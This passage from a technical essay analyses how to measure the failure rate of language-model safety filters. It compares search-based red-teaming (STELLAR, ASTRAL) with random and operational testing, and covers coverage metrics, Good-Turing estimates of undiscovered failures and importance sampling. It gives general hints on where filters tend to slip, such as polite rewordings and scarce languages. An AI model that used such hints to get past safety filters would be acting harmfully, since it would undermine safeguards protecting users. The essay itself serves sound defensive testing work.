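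In the worst case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding and repairing failures that hardly ever occur in use. Suppose testers repaired 50 kinds of failure found by a search, each of which occurs once in 10 billion real requests. The repairs would lower a failure rate in deployment of 3 in 100,000 by less than 0.02%, even though they would look like a lot of progress.

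The better method can also change as testing goes on. In one of their numerical examples, a program has one large failure region, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and 19 small ones, with a rate of 1 in 10,000 each. Debug testing finds the large region easily but almost never finds the small ones. After 400 tests, the expected remaining failure probability is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the probability is 0.0019 with debug testing and 0.0007 with operational testing. A developer might therefore start with a search and then test on samples of real traffic, though with a good filter the second stage would take far more tests than in this example.

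All these calculations assume that a repair removes the whole failure region and creates no new failures. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and note that a developer who knows which category a failed test came from may repair only the part of the problem in that category. For example, a classifier retrained on failed requests that are mostly slangy may learn to block slang but still let through the same requests in polite language. The filter's reliability in use would then improve much less than the formula predicts.

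When failures are already very rare in use, naive sampling will hardly ever find one to repair. Frankl and colleagues conclude that only debug testing then has some chance of improving the program further. But it can't show how reliable the program has become.

### Why the same tests cannot measure the repaired filter

Rerunning the failed tests after a repair is worthwhile, because a repair that doesn't stop those failures has clearly not worked. But passing them provides very little evidence about the deployment rate. The filter would pass if the developer had removed types A and B entirely, which would make the deployment rate zero. It would also pass if the developer had only blocked the exact wording of the 84 failed requests, which would leave the rate at almost exactly 3 in 100,000.

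Another problem with rerunning failed tests on a language model is that failures depend partly on chance. Suppose the developer changes nothing and reruns the 84 failed requests. The 80 type A requests each have a 10% chance of failing and the 4 type B requests each have a 2% chance, so only about 8 of the 84 would fail again. The result would look as if a repair had removed 90% of the failures. With real requests the drop would probably be smaller, because those that failed once tend to have a high failure probability per query. Sampling each request many times both before and after a repair solves this problem.

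Hamlet and Taylor point out that, for ordinary software, there is no reason to think tests have any further significance once developers have corrected the faults those tests exposed. They consider a release test built from debugging tests particularly untrustworthy because it concentrates on small, failure-prone categories, which are the wrong ones for gaining confidence that the software works in typical use.

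Testing on real traffic doesn't avoid this. Suppose the developer samples 300,000 real requests, finds the expected 9 failures, blocks those 9 wordings and reruns the same sample without a failure. Under the rule that n tests without a failure exclude rates above 3/n, the failure rate would seem to be at most 1 in 100,000, but the true rate is still nearly 3 in 100,000. The rule is valid only for tests that weren't used to change the filter.

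A new search after the repair can show whether different wordings of the same requests still get through, but it again produces a failure ratio. To measure the failure rate in deployment, the developer needs fresh requests, drawn either from traffic or from a distribution with known probabilities. In the second case, the developer can weight the results to correct for the targeting.

### What 100% coverage would show

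Failure counts don't reveal what a search never tried. Testers use coverage for this, and they measure it in several ways.

Coverage of **feature combinations** is the share of possible combinations that the search has tested at least once. STELLAR's safety study had 5,600 combinations, so 100% coverage would mean at least one request for each. That would show that the filter handles every combination correctly only if it treated all requests within a combination the same way, which Hamlet and Taylor call homogeneity. They see no practical way to guarantee homogeneity. Proving that all inputs in a category behave alike would amount to proving the program correct, which would make testing unnecessary.

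Böhme cites a related argument by Rushby that a software test provides little information about the cases around it, because software is discontinuous. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and predict how the rest will behave because physical behaviour is continuous. The argument may apply less strictly to language models, since a genetic search works only if similar requests often have similar results. But a small change of wording can still turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

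With a language model, a category can also pass by luck. If the tester's list contains only types A and B, one test of each gives 100% coverage, and there is an 88% chance that neither test fails. With ten tests of each, there is still a 28% chance that none fails.

A language model writes the requests, so a combination may also count as covered when the request doesn't express it. In the navigation study, two experts reviewed 50 requests generated for the assistant, and Sorokin and colleagues report an average validity of 93.5%.

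**t-way coverage** is the share of all combinations of values for any t features that appear in at least one test. Eight features with five values each have 390,625 full combinations, but 2,401 tests are enough for full 4-way coverage because each test covers many groups of four features at once. Full 4-way coverage would expose any failure that particular values of four or fewer features always trigger. It could miss failures that need five features together and failures that happen only some of the time.

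The navigation assistant from the earlier example fails only on slangy requests for a bakery with a rating of 4.5 or 5. A tester can cover every pair of values with 16 of the 48 combinations. But if the only slangy bakery request among them asks for a rating of 3.5, the assistant passes all 16 tests. This failure depends on all three features, so only 3-way coverage is certain to expose it, and that requires testing all 48 combinations.

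Coverage of **failure clusters** measures the variety of the failures a method found. In the STELLAR studies, the clusters come from the pooled failures of all the methods compared, and a method's coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one of its failures. A score of 100% would mean that the method found every kind of failure that any of the compared methods found, but other kinds could still exist. A method tested alone would have 100% coverage by definition, and adding a method that found other kinds of failure could lower that score even though the first method's failures were the same.

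**Neuron coverage** is the share of a neural network's internal units that at least one test has activated above some threshold. Researchers adapted it from code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Code coverage is of little use for a language model, which runs nearly the same code for every request. Neuron coverage counts each unit separately, so even at 100% coverage the tests may have missed failures that depend on many units being active together. Testers also need access to the model's internals to measure neuron coverage.

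All these coverage figures depend on how the tester defines the categories. Suppose a tester lists type B as one category and splits type A into nine subtypes. Testing every subtype of A but not B gives 90% coverage and misses the cause of two thirds of the failures in use, while testing only B gives 10%. If the tester instead split B into nine subtypes and left A whole, the two figures would swap, although the tests and the filter would be the same. Weighting each category by its share of traffic would help, but standard coverage figures don't include this weighting.

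### Evidence on coverage

Even for code, researchers have had trouble showing that higher coverage means better software. In 1998, Frankl and colleagues described attempts to establish the link as "at best preliminary". In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial faults each set detected. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argued that it is a mistake to hold the number of tests fixed in this kind of analysis, because testers who aim for higher coverage end up writing more tests.

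The results for neuron coverage are worse. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that increasing neuron coverage produced tests that detected fewer defects and looked less natural. They tested image models far smaller than today's language models, so their findings are a reason for caution more than direct evidence about safety filters.

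Hamlet and Taylor suggest why covering categories evenly may gain so little. They simulated programs whose inputs fall into categories with different failure rates, and compared running one test in each category with running the same number of tests drawn at random. In a basic set of simulations, random testing was always at least 80% as likely to find a failure as testing each category. The gap widened somewhat when the failure-prone categories were rare in ordinary use. They concluded that dividing inputs into categories helps only if it leads to more tests where failures are likely.

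The experiments on language models fit this conclusion fairly well. ASTRAL, which spreads its tests evenly, beat both random search and 4-way testing on only two of six models in the first STELLAR study. In the follow-up it again beat both on two of six models, and on one of those its lead over random search was less than one failure per run.

In the follow-up's tests on the open-source version of the car-control assistants, 4-way testing, which covers the inputs systematically, found 2.3 times as many failures as random search across three models, but those failures were less varied. When Sorokin and colleagues compared equal numbers of failures from each method, those from 4-way testing fell into 28% of the clusters, against 54% for random search.

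For the safety tests, the first STELLAR study reports the following shares of failure clusters reached by each method, in per cent.

| Model | STELLAR | ASTRAL | 4-way testing | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79 | 56 | 89 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 65 | 88 | 89 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 58 | 90 | 92 |
| Qwen | 86 | 61 | 91 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 78 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 93 | 96 | 96 |

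Random search reached more clusters than STELLAR on four models and tied with it on GPT-4o. STELLAR led only on GPT-5-chat, by two percentage points. Sorokin and colleagues argue that random search does well mainly on weak models, where failures are easy to trigger, and that STELLAR's lead on GPT-5-chat shows that it works well on hard ones.

The follow-up casts doubt on this. The first study compared all the failures each method had found, and STELLAR had found more, which gave it more chances to reach each cluster. When Sorokin and colleagues drew samples of equal size in the follow-up, random search reached more clusters than STELLAR on all six models. On GPT-4o, where the methods had tied at 93%, coverage was now 76% for random search and 58% for STELLAR. The gap was widest on GPT-OSS-120B, at 54% for random search and 25% for STELLAR, and this was one of the two models on which random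 search found the fewest failures. The follow-up also used a different clustering procedure, so the equal sample sizes may not explain the whole change.

The better comparison depends on the purpose. Equal-sized samples of failures show how varied each method's failures are, regardless of how many it finds. But a developer with two hours for testing gets all the failures a method finds in that time, and a larger number may make up for a lack of variety.

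Neither comparison measures safety. In the first study, STELLAR had its highest cluster coverage (98%) on GPT-5-chat, the model with the lowest failure ratio (27%). On Mistral 7B, its coverage was only 82% but its failure ratio was 80%. Reading high coverage as a sign of high risk would rank these two models in the wrong order, and reading it as a sign of safety would rank them correctly only by accident. Coverage describes the tests, not how often the model fails.

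### What coverage is good for

Coverage is most useful when it is low, because it shows a developer what to test next. If a search ran no tests in two of a developer's 13 categories of harm, the absence of failures there is no evidence that the filter works. A failure count can't reveal this gap, since an untested category adds zero to the count, just like a tested category where the search found no failures.

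Hamlet and Taylor, despite their paper's title, call testing by category an essential part of software development. It is particularly good at exposing cases that programmers forgot to handle. They also regard it as the only way to look for catastrophic failures so rare that they would otherwise first appear in use, when it is too late. Naive sampling is a poor way to find a failure that occurs once in 10 million requests, but a developer who can describe the kind of request that might cause it can test such requests directly.

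They suggest suspicion testing, which means putting more tests where there is reason to expect trouble, such as in code written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the project. For a safety filter, this might mean extra tests in languages that are scarce in the training data, or in categories where the developer has recently changed the rules.

Coverage also allows a developer to compare two versions of a filter, provided that both are tested with the same categories and the same number of tests in each. A difference in failures within a category can then reflect a difference between the versions. The tests have to be new to both versions, because a version that the developer repaired using them would have an unfair advantage. Even then, the version with fewer test failures overall could fail more often in deployment. For example, if the first version fails on half as many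 type A requests as the second, and the second fails on half as many type B requests as the first, the first has fewer failures when both types get the same number of tests. In deployment, however, the second fails less often, at 2 in 100,000 against 2.5.

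## What can tests say about failures not yet found?

Coverage depends on a list drawn up in advance, so it can't show how many kinds of failure the list is missing. The failures already found give some indication of how many kinds remain. If the same few kinds keep coming up, the tests have probably found most of the kinds they are going to find, but if most kinds came up only once, there are probably many more. Statisticians can use this pattern to estimate the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure, but the estimate requires conditions that a genetic search doesn't meet.

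### Kinds of failure as species

Ecologists have a similar difficulty when they survey a rainforest. In one survey mentioned in *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare. They found 6,144 species and had to estimate how many they had missed. *STADS* applies the ecologists' methods to software. Each test corresponds to a captured animal, and what the program does in that test corresponds to the animal's species. For a safety filter, each kind of failure can be treated as a species, and all the tests without a failure as one very common species.

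The Good-Turing method estimates the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next test shows a kind of failure not yet seen. The estimate is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once divided by the number of tests. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 requests at random from a fixed generator, and 60 of them end in failures of nine kinds. Three kinds account for 52 of the failures, two kinds appeared twice each, and four kinds appeared once. The estimated discovery probability is then 4 in 10,000.

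To see why this works, let pᵢ be the probability that a single test shows kind i. The chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected total probability of the undiscovered kinds, U, is therefore

E[U] = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The chance that kind i appears in exactly one of the n tests is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, since the one appearance can come in any of them. If f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared once, then

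E[f₁/n] = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is almost 1 for a rare kind. So f₁/n is very slightly too high on average. The tester can calculate it without knowing how many kinds exist or how common they are. Alan Turing devised the estimate while working on the Enigma code. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that he gave his colleague I. J. Good a simple demonstration of it, which Good later forgot.

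The estimate of U, 4 in 10,000, is much smaller than the failure ratio of 60 in 10,000 because it excludes the kinds of failure the tester already knows about. If the developer fixed all nine of those kinds completely and broke nothing else, the failure rate on requests from the same generator would fall to U.

Four is a small count, so the estimate is imprecise. Chang and colleagues compare several confidence intervals for it. One based on the Poisson distribution gives 1.1 to 10.2 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. By their rule of thumb, a normal approximation is preferable for this sample, and it gives 0 to 9.5 in 10,000. If no kind had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but the upper end of the Poisson interval would still be 3.7 in 10,000, close to the 3/n bound for tests without a failure.

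A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, calculated the estimate's largest typical error. For 10,000 tests, it is about 0.8 percentage points, or 20 times the estimate in the example. But that worst case occurs when there are nearly 12,000 equally likely kinds, which is very unlike a filter that rarely fails.

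### How many kinds remain

A common estimate of how many kinds of failure are still undiscovered, named after the statistician Anne Chao, is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. In the example, this is 4²/(2 × 2), or four more kinds.

If all the rare kinds are equally likely and each appears λ times on average in the n tests, the expected numbers of kinds that appear zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number of unseen kinds can therefore be estimated by squaring the number that appeared once and dividing by twice the number that appeared twice. If some kinds are much rarer than others, the true number of unseen kinds is higher on average than this formula gives, so the Chao estimate is better read as a minimum. It is also unstable. With four kinds seen once, the estimate would be eight if only one kind had appeared twice, and two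 if four had.

Böhme also gives formulas for what further testing would achieve. By these formulas, another 10,000 tests would on average find about 2.5 of the four remaining kinds and lower the discovery probability to about 1.5 in 10,000. The formulas in effect treat the undiscovered kinds as equally likely, so they overstate what further testing would achieve over long periods if some are very rare.

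The combined probability of the undiscovered kinds of failure is more useful to know than their number. A thousand kinds that each occur once in a billion requests together cause one failure per million requests, while a single undiscovered kind could cause a hundred times as many.

### What the estimates assume

The derivation assumes that every test is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. A language model's randomness doesn't violate this assumption. Böhme distinguishes tests whose results vary by chance, which the statistics can handle, from tests whose results depend on earlier tests. Starting a fresh conversation for every request keeps the results independent, but if the assistant remembers earlier conversations, they may still depend on earlier tests.

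The tester also needs a rule for when two failures are of the same kind, which is hard to set for language models. The developer from earlier sampled 300,000 real requests and found nine failures, three of type A and six of type B. If A and B each count as one kind, neither kind appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. If each wording counts as its own kind, all nine appeared once, so the estimate is 3 in 100,000.

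Which answer is right depends on the repair. If the developer removes both types completely, no failures remain. If the developer only blocks the nine wordings, the rate stays at almost exactly 3 in 100,000, and Good-Turing gives the correct figure, whereas rerunning the sample would have shown no failures. The kinds of failure counted therefore have to match what a repair removes. Clustering failures by their embeddings, as Sorokin and colleagues did, doesn't ensure this, and f₁ would change with the similarity threshold.

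A single answer can also fail in several new ways at once, in which case f₁/n estimates the expected number of new kinds per test, which can exceed 1. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, correct for this by counting the tests that contain at least one kind found in no other test. They tried the correction on eight programs, using the pieces of code that a test reached as the "kinds". For the database program SQLite, the standard estimate was off by 8.5 times the true value on average, and the corrected one by 14%. Across the eight programs, the correction reduced the median error to about a fifth. The standard estimate was mostly too high, which is the safer direction. These results come from tests with a fixed distribution.

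Finally, the estimates cover only failures that the judge can detect. If the judge always labels a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, that kind will not appear in any of the counts, including f₁.

### Why a genetic search breaks them

In a genetic search, the tests are not independent draws. Each generation depends on the results of the last, so the distribution keeps changing.

Researchers have studied this problem in fuzzers. A blackbox fuzzer makes random changes to a fixed set of starting inputs, called seeds. A greybox fuzzer adds an input to the seeds whenever that input reaches new code, so it resembles a genetic search. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that each new seed changes the distribution of inputs the fuzzer generates. The chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the run, which biases any estimate that pools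 all the tests, an effect known as adaptive bias.

For example, suppose a search runs 9,000 tests on requests that never cause a failure. A mutation then leads it to a new sort of request, and in the next 1,000 tests it finds four kinds of failure, once each. Pooling all the tests gives an estimate of 4 in 10,000 for the chance that the next test finds a new kind of failure. The last 1,000 tests alone give 4 in 1,000, which is the better estimate.

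Another problem is that the descendants of a failed test tend to fail in the same way. A kind of failure that would have appeared once among independent draws may appear 30 times and no longer count toward f₁. Once the search on the navigation assistant has filled its population with slangy requests for bakeries, there may be no kind of failure that appeared exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. Zero may be nearly correct for the next test, which will probably be another slangy request for a bakery. But the estimate reflects how narrow the search has become, and the assistant could still have many other weaknesses.

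Böhme's 2018 study ran the greybox fuzzer AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found reasonably low bias despite the fuzzer's adaptation. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing "systematically and substantially" underestimate the true risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who relied on them might stop while the real risk was still far too high, and might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level.

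Böhme and colleagues introduced two new classes of estimators to correct for this. The later study by Lee and Böhme shows how hard the correction is. They tested two existing estimators for greybox fuzzing, and an improved version of one of them, on eight programs, with twenty 24-hour runs per program. The table converts the estimators' average logarithmic errors into factors.

| Estimator | Average error | Range across the eight programs |
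|---|---|---|
| Reset | About 2,600 times too low | 100 to 195,000 times too low |
| Mean local | About 70 times too high | 13 to 740 times too high |
| Mean local, corrected for kinds that appear together | About 33 times too high | 2 to 680 times too high |

The mean local estimator makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them. It assigns a 50% chance of producing something new to any seed the fuzzer hasn't used yet, which is one reason the average is too high. If errors of the same size applied to a true discovery probability of 4 in 10,000, the reset estimator would give about 1 in 7 million, and the two versions of mean local would give 2.8% and 1.3%. Overestimating is the safer error, but a developer could hardly base a release decision on estimates this far off.

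Liyanage describes another approach, which is to extrapolate from early tests. In experiments with the fuzzer LibFuzzer, the discovery probability fell roughly in a straight line against the number of tests when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. For most programs, a line fitted to the first 10,000 tests explained over 97% of the variation across a billion tests. I would want to see the same pattern in searches on language models before relying on it there, since a change in the judge's scoring or the mutation rules could alter the curve.

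A simpler solution is to keep the estimate separate from the genetic search. The random search in the STELLAR studies draws combinations of features independently from a fixed distribution, so Good-Turing applies to it, at least if the model that writes the requests also works the same way throughout. A tester could use most of the test budget for the genetic search and the rest for random tests that supply the estimate. The random tests find fewer failures, however, so the interval is wide.

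### The tester's probability and the users' probability

Even with independent tests, the discovery probability applies only to the distribution the tester draws from. Suppose the hypothetical filter from earlier has another weakness, type C, that the tester's list of features can't express. Type C makes up 1 in 10,000 real requests, and the filter fails on half of them. That adds 5 failures per 100,000 requests, more than types A and B together. The tester's generator never writes a type C request, so once the tester has found A and B, the discovery probability is zero. The estimate would correctly approach zero as testing continued, but it would not account for type C, the largest source of failures in deployment.

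The estimate can also be too high, because the four kinds of failure that appeared once in the tester's 10,000 requests may depend on combinations of slang, filler words and typing errors that real users almost never produce.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose to get around this by using the same formula with each draw being a real user's encounter with the software, for example during a beta test. If s defects appeared exactly once in n independent draws, s/n estimates the probability that the next user encounters a defect nobody has seen yet. The developer doesn't need to know how people use the software, because the frequency of each defect already reflects it.

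Their theorem gives a new justification for the formula. They model the defects as ordinary ones, each with its own probability, plus a reservoir of countless defects so rare that no two users meet the same one. They look for the probabilities that make the observed data most likely. Defects that appeared at least twice must be ordinary. If the s defects that appeared once have a total probability of Q, treating them as ordinary gives a likelihood of at most (Q/s)ˢ, while treating them as draws from the reservoir gives Qˢ. The second is at least sˢ times as high, or 256 times for four defects. The most likely total probability of the reservoir is then s/n.

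Some defects that appeared once will be ordinary ones that happened not to appear again. Assigning them all to the reservoir makes s/n too high on average, which is why the paper calls it an upper bound, but it may not be too high in a particular sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the formula only on synthetic data, including a population of 20 equally likely defects.

| Draws | Average estimate | Average true probability | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true value |
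|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 draws, the estimated bound was below the true value in almost half the samples. A developer who wants a reliable upper bound also needs a confidence interval. The paper describes the estimate as noisy and mentions inequalities that could be used to add a margin.

In this simulation every draw hits one of the 20 defects, but most requests to a safety filter don't end in a failure, so n for a filter has to include all requests. A developer who counted only the 60 failures in the earlier example would get 4/60, or 6.7%. That is the share of failures that are of a new kind, and it is 167 times the chance that the next request produces a new kind of failure.

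The data are also harder to get for a filter. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public bug archives, where most defects have a single report no matter how many users encountered them. If every defect had exactly one report, s/n would be 100%. They recommend automatic records such as crash reports, but a filter doesn't crash when it lets harmful content through, and a user who wanted the content has no reason to report it. The developer would have to run a judge over a random sample of traffic, much as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated conversations. Real requests also may not be independent, since one person can send hundreds of variations on the same request, and a jailbreak posted online can reach many people in a day.

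The estimate can also be too low after the developer repairs a defect that users found. Suppose 10% of an app's users crash at the sign-in screen, and another defect behind that screen would crash all of them again. The first defect appears many times and the second never does, so s/n can be zero, but 10% of users will still crash after the first is repaired. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their estimate automatically covers defects hidden behind other defects. That is correct while the defect in front is undiscovered, since the hidden defect can't reach more users than the one in front does, but not after the developer has found and repaired the one in front. They do say that the estimate is valid only for the software as it stands, so the developer would need a new sample after the repair.

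### A bound from the number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, ask how unreliable a program can still be if it started with N faults, has been in use for a time t, and had each fault repaired as soon as it caused a failure. Their approach doesn't use the observed failures.

A fault that causes failures at rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt) of remaining undetected after t requests. Its expected contribution to the remaining failure rate is therefore λe^(−λt). This contribution is small for frequent faults, which someone has almost certainly found, and for rare ones, which hardly ever cause a failure. The table shows this for t = 1 million requests.

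| Failures per million requests | Chance that the fault is still there | Expected contribution per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |

The contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that on average, so the expected failure rate after time t is at most

N / (e t)

With 20 initial faults and a million requests, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is 20/2,718,000, or about 7 in a million. The 3/n rule would give a bound of 3 in a million after a million tests without a failure, but Bishop and Bloomfield's bound allows for failures during those requests. It limits the expected failure rate, so an individual program can have a higher one. The bound is pessimistic for most programs because it is reached only if every fault has a failure rate of 1/t, which is one in a million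 here. If the faults' rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the expected rate is about a quarter of the bound.

Bishop and Bloomfield checked the theory against data from PODS, an earlier experiment in which three versions of a program had 31 distinct faults between them. Most of the observed times between failures were longer than the bound. This was a favourable case, because the test inputs came from a known, stable distribution and the researchers already knew the number of faults.

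A language model filter doesn't fit the theory nearly as well. The theory assumes that

- repairing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged
- the mix of inputs is stable
- every failure leads to immediate detection and repair.

Retraining a classifier on some failures can improve or worsen how it handles many other requests. Bishop and Bloomfield show that a bad repair matters little in the long run, because further use will expose the new fault too. They also show that regular changes in use average out over time. Neither argument helps much if the developer retrains the filter every few weeks, or if attackers keep adapting their methods to it.

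Undetected failures are a more serious problem. Bishop and Bloomfield find that if each fault in a program has to cause d failures before someone repairs it, the bound becomes d times as large. If a developer notices only one in 100 of the filter's failures, the bound for 20 faults after a million requests rises from 7 to about 740 in a million.

The number of initial faults, N, is perhaps the hardest input to estimate. For ordinary software, engineers can estimate it from the number of lines of code, but there is no similar rule for a neural network. An N of 20 might be reasonable if each repair covers a whole type of request, but N could be in the millions if each repair covers only a single wording. With a million faults, the bound after a million requests is 37%. Bishop and Bloomfield describe the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and repair never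 change the failure rate.

The million requests also have to come from real use, so a developer can't count the tests from a genetic search towards t. Bishop and Povyakalo make a similar point about protection systems in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. They say the number of tests in each class should be proportional to how often that class occurs, and they give a way to estimate a confidence bound when the mix of tests differs from the mix in operation.

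## Can failures found by targeted testing be reweighted into a rate?

Targeted tests can be used to estimate the deployment failure rate if the tester knows the probability with which each test was drawn. A targeted plan runs some requests far more often than users send them, so failures on those requests should count for less. Importance sampling calculates how much less. It can reduce the amount of testing needed by a factor of hundreds, but it can't correct for kinds of failure that the targeted tests leave out. It also requires the probability of drawing each test, which a genetic search doesn't supply.

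### How the weights work

Suppose a tester draws requests from a proposal distribution Q instead of the deployment distribution D. The importance weight of request x is

w(x) = D(x) / Q(x)

A request that the tests include 1,000 times as often as real traffic does has a weight of 1/1,000. The tester adds up the weights of all the tests that failed and divides by the total number of tests. On average, each test contributes

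Σ Q(x) · w(x) · p(x) = Σ D(x) · p(x) = r

Q(x) cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal the tester picks, as long as Q(x) is above zero for every request that users send and the filter can fail on.

The table applies this to the hypothetical filter from earlier, which fails on 10% of type A requests and 2% of type B requests. The tester runs 1,000 tests.

| Type | Share of traffic | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Sum of weights |
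|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 45% | 1/4,500 | 45 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 1/450 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Other | 99.89% | 10% | About 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 54 | 0.03 |

Dividing 0.03 by 1,000 gives 3 in 100,000, which is the true rate, even though 5.4% of the tests failed. With naive sampling, 1,000 tests would have a 97% chance of finding no failures.

The weights are only as accurate as the traffic shares used to calculate them. If the tester believed that type B made up 1 in 2,000 requests instead of 1 in 1,000, the same tests would give an estimated failure rate of 2 in 100,000.

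### More failures can mean a worse estimate

The table shows expected numbers, and a real set of tests would vary around them. The variance of the estimate from n tests is

(1/n) · ( Σ D(x)² p(x) / Q(x) − r² )

In the example, the standard error is 23% of the rate, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 4.3 in 100,000. Naive sampling would need about 655,000 tests to reach the same precision.

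The best proposal minimizes this variance. Moving a test from one type of request to another stops helping when D(x)² p(x) / Q(x)² is the same for all types, so the ideal Q(x) is proportional to D(x) · √p(x). Using this formula exactly requires knowing p(x), but even a rough guess at p(x) helps a lot.

| Split of 1,000 tests | Expected failures | Standard error as a share of the rate |
|---|---|---|
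| Same as real traffic | 0.03 | 577% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 84 | 33% |
| 45% A, 45% B, 10% other | 54 | 23% |
| 18% A, 82% B (ideal) | 35 | 18% |

The second row is the split from the earlier example of a search. It finds the most failures but gives the least precise estimate of the three targeted plans. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that explains why. If s is the share of tests that fail, the variance relative to the squared rate is

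(1/n) · [ (1 − s)/s + χ²/s ]

The first term is large when few tests produce failures. The second is large when the mix of failures differs between the tests and deployment. χ² measures that difference and is zero when the mixes are the same. Type A causes a third of the failures in deployment but 95% of the failures in the tests under the 80/20 split. The estimate for that split therefore depends heavily on the four expected failures of type B, each of which has 40 times the weight of a type A failure. The two terms are 11 and 101 for the 80/20 split, and 18 and 33 for the equal split. A search that ranks tests only by closeness to failure reduces the first term but may increase the second.

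### When a kind of failure is missing

Now suppose the tester doesn't know about type B and runs 900 tests of type A and 100 of other requests, none of them type B. About 90 of the type A tests fail, each with a weight of 1/9,000, so the estimate is 1 in 100,000, a third of the true rate.

The tester calculates the reported error from the observed failures, so it does not reveal that the estimate is wrong. The error comes to 10% of the estimate, which gives an interval of 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000. The wrong estimate therefore looks more than twice as precise as the right one. All 90 failures also have the same weight, which a tester would normally take as a good sign. Yang and colleagues warn that measures of how evenly the weights are spread cannot show that the tests cover failures nobody has observed.

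The standard precaution is defensive mixing, which means drawing a fixed share of the tests from the deployment distribution. If that share is 10%, every request that users send has some chance of being tested, and no weight can exceed 10. The estimate is then unbiased again, so its average over many repetitions is correct, but in this example almost no single estimate is close to the true rate. The 100 tests drawn from real traffic have only a 0.2% chance of including a type B failure. Without one, the tester still reports about 1 in 100,000. With one, a single failure with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1%, more than 300 times the true rate.

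The tests drawn from real traffic are more useful as a separate check. If none of the 100 shows a new kind of failure, the 3/n rule limits the combined rate of all the missed kinds to about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 such tests. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of tests needed to measure known kinds of failure, but ruling out unknown kinds takes as many tests as it does with naive sampling. Even in the successful example, the interval of 1.7 to 4.3 in 100,000 is valid only if the filter never fails on the other 99.89% of traffic, which 100 tests can't establish.

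### From a genetic search to a proposal distribution

A genetic search produces many failures but no weights for them. Each test depends on earlier results, but the results could still be weighted if the program recorded the probability of each test given everything before it, because each weighted result would still have the right average. A search like STELLAR doesn't record these probabilities, and they would be hard to work out. The chance of drawing a particular combination of features depends on the current population, the tournaments, crossover, mutation and the removal of near-duplicates. A language model then turns the combination into a request, so the calculation must also include the probability of that wording.

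The weights would also be extreme. Suppose some combination differs from every member of the population in all eight of STELLAR's features. To produce it, mutation would have to change all eight at once, which would happen less than once in 23 million attempts at STELLAR's mutation rate. If the filter failed on that combination, the search would almost certainly miss it.

Wu and Hilton (2024) state in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any method of searching for failures can become an importance sampling method if the tester can compute the required ratios. For a genetic search, the practical way to compute these ratios is in two stages.

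1. Run the search, then use its failures to build an explicit proposal distribution with known probabilities, and mix it with the deployment distribution.
2. Fix this distribution, draw fresh tests from it, and estimate the rate from those tests alone.

The second stage needs fresh tests because the search selected the old ones for failing. As in the earlier example of rerunning failed tests, only about 10% of the type A failures would recur. If the tester built the proposal around the wordings that failed and reused their old results, the estimate for type A would be about ten times too high.

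One way to build the proposal is the cross-entropy method, which Kim and colleagues use in their study of school mathematics problems. It begins with a starting distribution for each feature and repeats four steps:

- draw a batch of tests from the current proposal
- keep the failures and give each its importance weight
- calculate the weighted share of failures that has each feature value
- move the proposal part of the way towards those shares.

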